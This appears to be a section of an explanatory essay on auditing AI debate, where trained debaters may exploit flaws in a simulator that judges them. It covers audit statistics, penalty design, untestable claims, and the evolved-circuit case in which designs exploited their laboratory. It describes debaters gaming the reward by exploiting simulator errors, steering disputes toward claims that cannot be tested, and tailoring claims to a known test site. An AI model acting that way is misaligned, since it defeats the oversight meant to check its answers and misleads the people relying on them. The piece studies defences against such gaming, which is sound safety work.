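An audit can provide the missing probability. Suppose the judge draws disputes at random, has people settle each one with real flights, and finds that the simulator was right every time. If the simulator's error rate were *p*, the chance of *n* tests without an error would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%.$$

If 300 tests find no errors, the error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The limit is about 10% for 30 tests without an error and about 0.1% for 3,000. If one of the 300 tests finds an error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

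The limit applies only to the mix of disputes the judge sampled from. In the drone example, testing open-air disputes would never reveal the flaw, no matter how many tests the judge ordered. The table also assumes that every test gives the right verdict.

| Where the 300 disputes come from | Expected errors found | Error rate the audit suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Open air only | 0 | At most about 1% |
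| Ordinary use | 3 | About 1% |
| Debates, half of them about walls | 150 | About 50% |

The sample from ordinary use would probably show that the simulator has a flaw, but it would greatly understate how often the flaw decides debates. The judge therefore has to sample from the disputes that trained debaters actually bring (the induced distribution).

Individual flights also provide much weaker evidence than tests of whole disputes. If operators make 300 flights in ordinary use and compare the overall success rate with the simulator's, chance will typically shift the result by about 1.3 percentage points, while the simulator's average error is only 0.27 points. They would need about 26,000 flights to detect an error that small, and the average still wouldn't show that all of the error comes from walls.

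Testing a dispute takes several flights because A's claim is about a success rate. With 30 ten-minute flights per dispute, 300 disputes would keep one drone in the air for about 62 days, or ten drones for about six. This is practical for an audit but not for settling every practice debate.

### Auditing debaters who keep learning

Audits have to continue as long as the debaters can change, because further training can make an earlier result obsolete. A single sample collected over several months can obscure a newly learned exploit, since it averages the debaters' recent behaviour with their behaviour from before they learned it.

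A related problem is that an AI system's error rate may rise as it meets new kinds of work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes continuous training to prevent this. In its example, an AI agent does research for an AI company inside an isolated data centre. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers regularly retrain the system under the same reward rules.

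Retraining keeps the system under pressure to win debates, and the plan relies on the verdicts mostly rewarding correct answers. UK AISI expects random errors in those verdicts to average out during training but is concerned about systematic ones. If a flawed simulator decides the debates, each round of retraining rewards the exploit again. An audit adds a result from outside the simulator, which can change the debaters' rewards and show engineers what to repair. Buhl and colleagues also recommend repeating the debate about an important research paper several times and using the paper only if it passes every time. But if the oracle is a flawed simulator, the repeated debates could all end in the same wrong answer.

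The delay before an audit finds an exploit also matters. If the judge tests each win with a probability of 1%, the first false win to be tested is, on average, the hundredth. This average stays the same if A uses the exploit in one debate out of fifty instead of every debate, but the false wins are spread over a longer period.

Whether a hundred false wins are acceptable depends on the harm they do. The safety case sketch applies to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm. Because nobody knows where the reward signal fails, the sketch assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome. A hundred wrongly approved drone routes might delay some parcels, or they might cause drones to fall on people. If drones could fall on people, the judge should order real tests before the verdict takes effect.

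### How large the penalty has to be

An audit can also discourage exploits if a debater loses enough when a test overturns its win. Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1. The judge tests a share *q* of wins, and an overturned win counts as a loss and costs a further *c*. If real tests always expose a false claim, the average payoff from exploiting the simulator is

$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times(-1-c)=1-2q-qc.$$

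What A could earn honestly determines how large *c* must be. If honesty would bring a tie, which pays 0, the exploit stops paying when

$$c>\frac{1}{q}-2.$$

If an honest A would lose, because its opponent has the true answer, the exploit has to pay less than −1. This requires

$$c>\frac{2}{q}-2.$$

| Share of wins tested | Penalty needed if honesty would tie | Penalty needed if honesty would lose |
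|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 198 |
| 5% | 18 | 38 |
| 10% | 8 | 18 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 |

A debater assigned to the false side usually faces the harder case. In that case, at a testing rate of 1%, the penalty for one overturned win has to be about 200 times the reward for an ordinary win.

A may have difficulty learning from such a large but rare penalty. It could win 69 debates with an exploit before the chance that the judge had tested any of them reached 50%, and every untested win would reinforce the exploit. Testing more wins and using a smaller penalty would give A the same average incentive with more regular feedback, but would require more flights.

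The penalty also shouldn't go to the opponent, even though debate is normally zero-sum. With *q* = 1% and *c* = 300, A loses about 2 points on average by making a false claim that B lets pass. If B received whatever A lost, B would gain about 2 points on average by staying silent and hoping for an audit, but only 1 by refuting the claim. If nobody receives the penalty, B still has a reason to object, but the game is no longer zero-sum, so proofs that assume a zero-sum game may not apply.

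### Tests that punish honest debaters

Real tests are noisy, so an honest debater may occasionally incur the penalty. Suppose the judge tests A's claim that the drone stays on course in at least 90% of flights by running 30 real flights, and overturns the claim if the drone strays on seven or more.

| Real success rate | Is the claim true? | Chance that the test overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 84% |
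| 88% | No | 6% |
| 91% | Yes | 1.5% |
| 95% | Yes | 0.06% |

The test misses the large error near walls 16% of the time, so the penalties at a 1% testing rate have to rise from 98 to about 117 and from 198 to about 236. The test nearly always passes a claim that is only slightly false, which may be acceptable if a two-point difference doesn't matter to the operator.

An honest debater whose drone succeeds on 91% of flights would face the penalty about once in 6,500 wins. With *c* = 236, this lowers the average value of a win only from 1 to about 0.96. But a test can be biased. If the test field is much windier than the disputed route, real flights there might overturn half the true claims of this kind. Winning with a true claim would then be worth about −0.19 on average, so an honest debater would do better to settle for a tie.

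Let *s* be the chance that a test overturns a false claim and *f* the chance that it overturns a true one. To deter a debater who would otherwise lose, while still making it worthwhile to defend a true claim instead of accepting a tie, the penalty has to satisfy

$$\frac{2}{qs}<c+2<\frac{1}{qf}.$$

A penalty can deter debaters from exploiting simulator flaws without discouraging honest debaters only if *f* is less than half of *s*. A judge with a poor test can't solve this by raising the penalty, because a higher penalty also discourages honest debaters. Running more flights per test reduces the noise, and using a better-matched site reduces the bias.

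### Claims that nobody can test

Some claims are too dangerous to test, such as how badly a drone would injure people if it flew into a crowd. Others take too long to test, such as a claim that a rotor bearing will last ten years. Claims about next winter's storms depend on events that haven't happened yet. Claims about rare accidents can require too many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a drone crashes on at most one flight in a million, the operator would need about three million flights without a crash, which would take a single drone 57 years of nonstop flying at ten minutes per flight.

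Penalties have no effect on such claims, because with *q* = 0 an exploit earns a reward of 1 whatever *c* is. If the judge tests 1% of all wins but can't test any claims about crashes, a debater with a false answer has a reason to steer the dispute toward crashes. The audit could then find fewer errors because the debaters had moved to claims it can't test. Its 300 successful tests would put an upper limit on the error rate only for disputes that people can test, so the judge should also record how many disputes they can't.

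Sometimes people can measure part of what the claim depends on. They could hold a drone on a rig near a wall, measure the sideways force, and compare it with the simulated force. This would expose the airflow missing from the simulator without risking a crash. But a measurement in light wind may not hold in a storm, and O'Hagan's examples show that a model can fit the available data and still fail badly outside the range of those data.

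Accidents can also provide data that a judge could not get by ordering a test. Kennedy and O'Hagan, for example, illustrated their method with measurements from a radiation release at Tomsk. But such records are scarce and may come from conditions unlike the disputed ones. For claims about the future, the judge can wait until the outcome is known to impose the penalty, but the debaters may have changed many times by then.

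The remaining option is to bar a simulator from settling an untestable claim on its own. This removes the reward for exploiting the simulator's flaws, but it also prevents an honest debater from winning with a correct simulation.

### Circuits that made use of their laboratory

A real test can also have exploitable flaws. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical signal, using physical circuits instead of a simulator. Switches on a board could connect ten transistors in many ways. A computer set the switches, measured the resulting circuit, and bred new designs from the ones that scored best.

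The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second. For a signal with average strength *a* and average frequency *f* above 60 cycles per second, the score was

$$a+k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}}-\left|f_{\text{target}}-f\right|\right).$$

The fraction rewarded a steady frequency, the bracket rewarded closeness to the target, and *k* set the weight of both. The first term rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so evolution needed something else to select for at first.

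Ten of the 20 runs produced circuits that really oscillated, with a frequency within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits had apparently picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time for the circuits to score well.

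Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through it to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after the computer reset the switches, whether or not the iron was on, but only if it set them in the original order.

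The circuits did this without intent, as did the agents in simulated physics. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution can exploit any physical property of a circuit's environment that affects the circuit's behaviour.

A debater would get far fewer chances to learn by trial and error than the computer, which could set up and measure a circuit in about a hundredth of a second. A single drone flight takes ten minutes, and the judge audits only a small share of wins. But a debater could reason about the test site. If it knew that the operator always tested drones behind a hangar that blocks the west wind, it could make claims that hold there but fail elsewhere.

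### Making real tests harder to exploit

One remedy is a blind test. The judge draws the disputes for audit after the verdict, and the debaters don't learn in advance where or when the flights will take place, so they can't easily prepare a claim for a particular test. The people flying the drone don't know which result would favour which debater, so they have less opportunity to help one side. Blinding would not have stopped the evolved circuits, however, because selection rewarded whatever scored well, which required no knowledge of the test. Debaters trained on the results of blind tests could still pick up habits that suit the test site.

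Before the debate, the judge can also fix the wind range, the drone, the number of flights and what counts as a failure. A debater then can't dismiss a bad result by saying the weather was wrong, or ask for more flights until the numbers look better. But people can fix only the conditions they think of. Layzell did not anticipate the radio signals, although he had guarded against interference from Britain's 50 Hz mains supply by giving no credit for frequencies below 60 Hz.

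Testing at a second site can expose a dependence that nobody anticipated. For example, a circuit that amplifies radio signals from nearby computers should fail in a room without computers. But another laboratory might also be full of computers, just as two simulators can share a flaw. The second site needs to differ from the first in ways that might matter, and choosing those differences requires some idea of what could go wrong.

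Testing at a second site can also lead the judge to reject a true claim. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in a working oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. The original circuit did oscillate at the target frequency, but a claim that any copy would do the same was false. Before ordering the test, the judge has to settle whether the debaters are arguing about the original or about every copy. For the drone, this means stating whether the claim covers one drone on one route or every drone of that model on every similar route.
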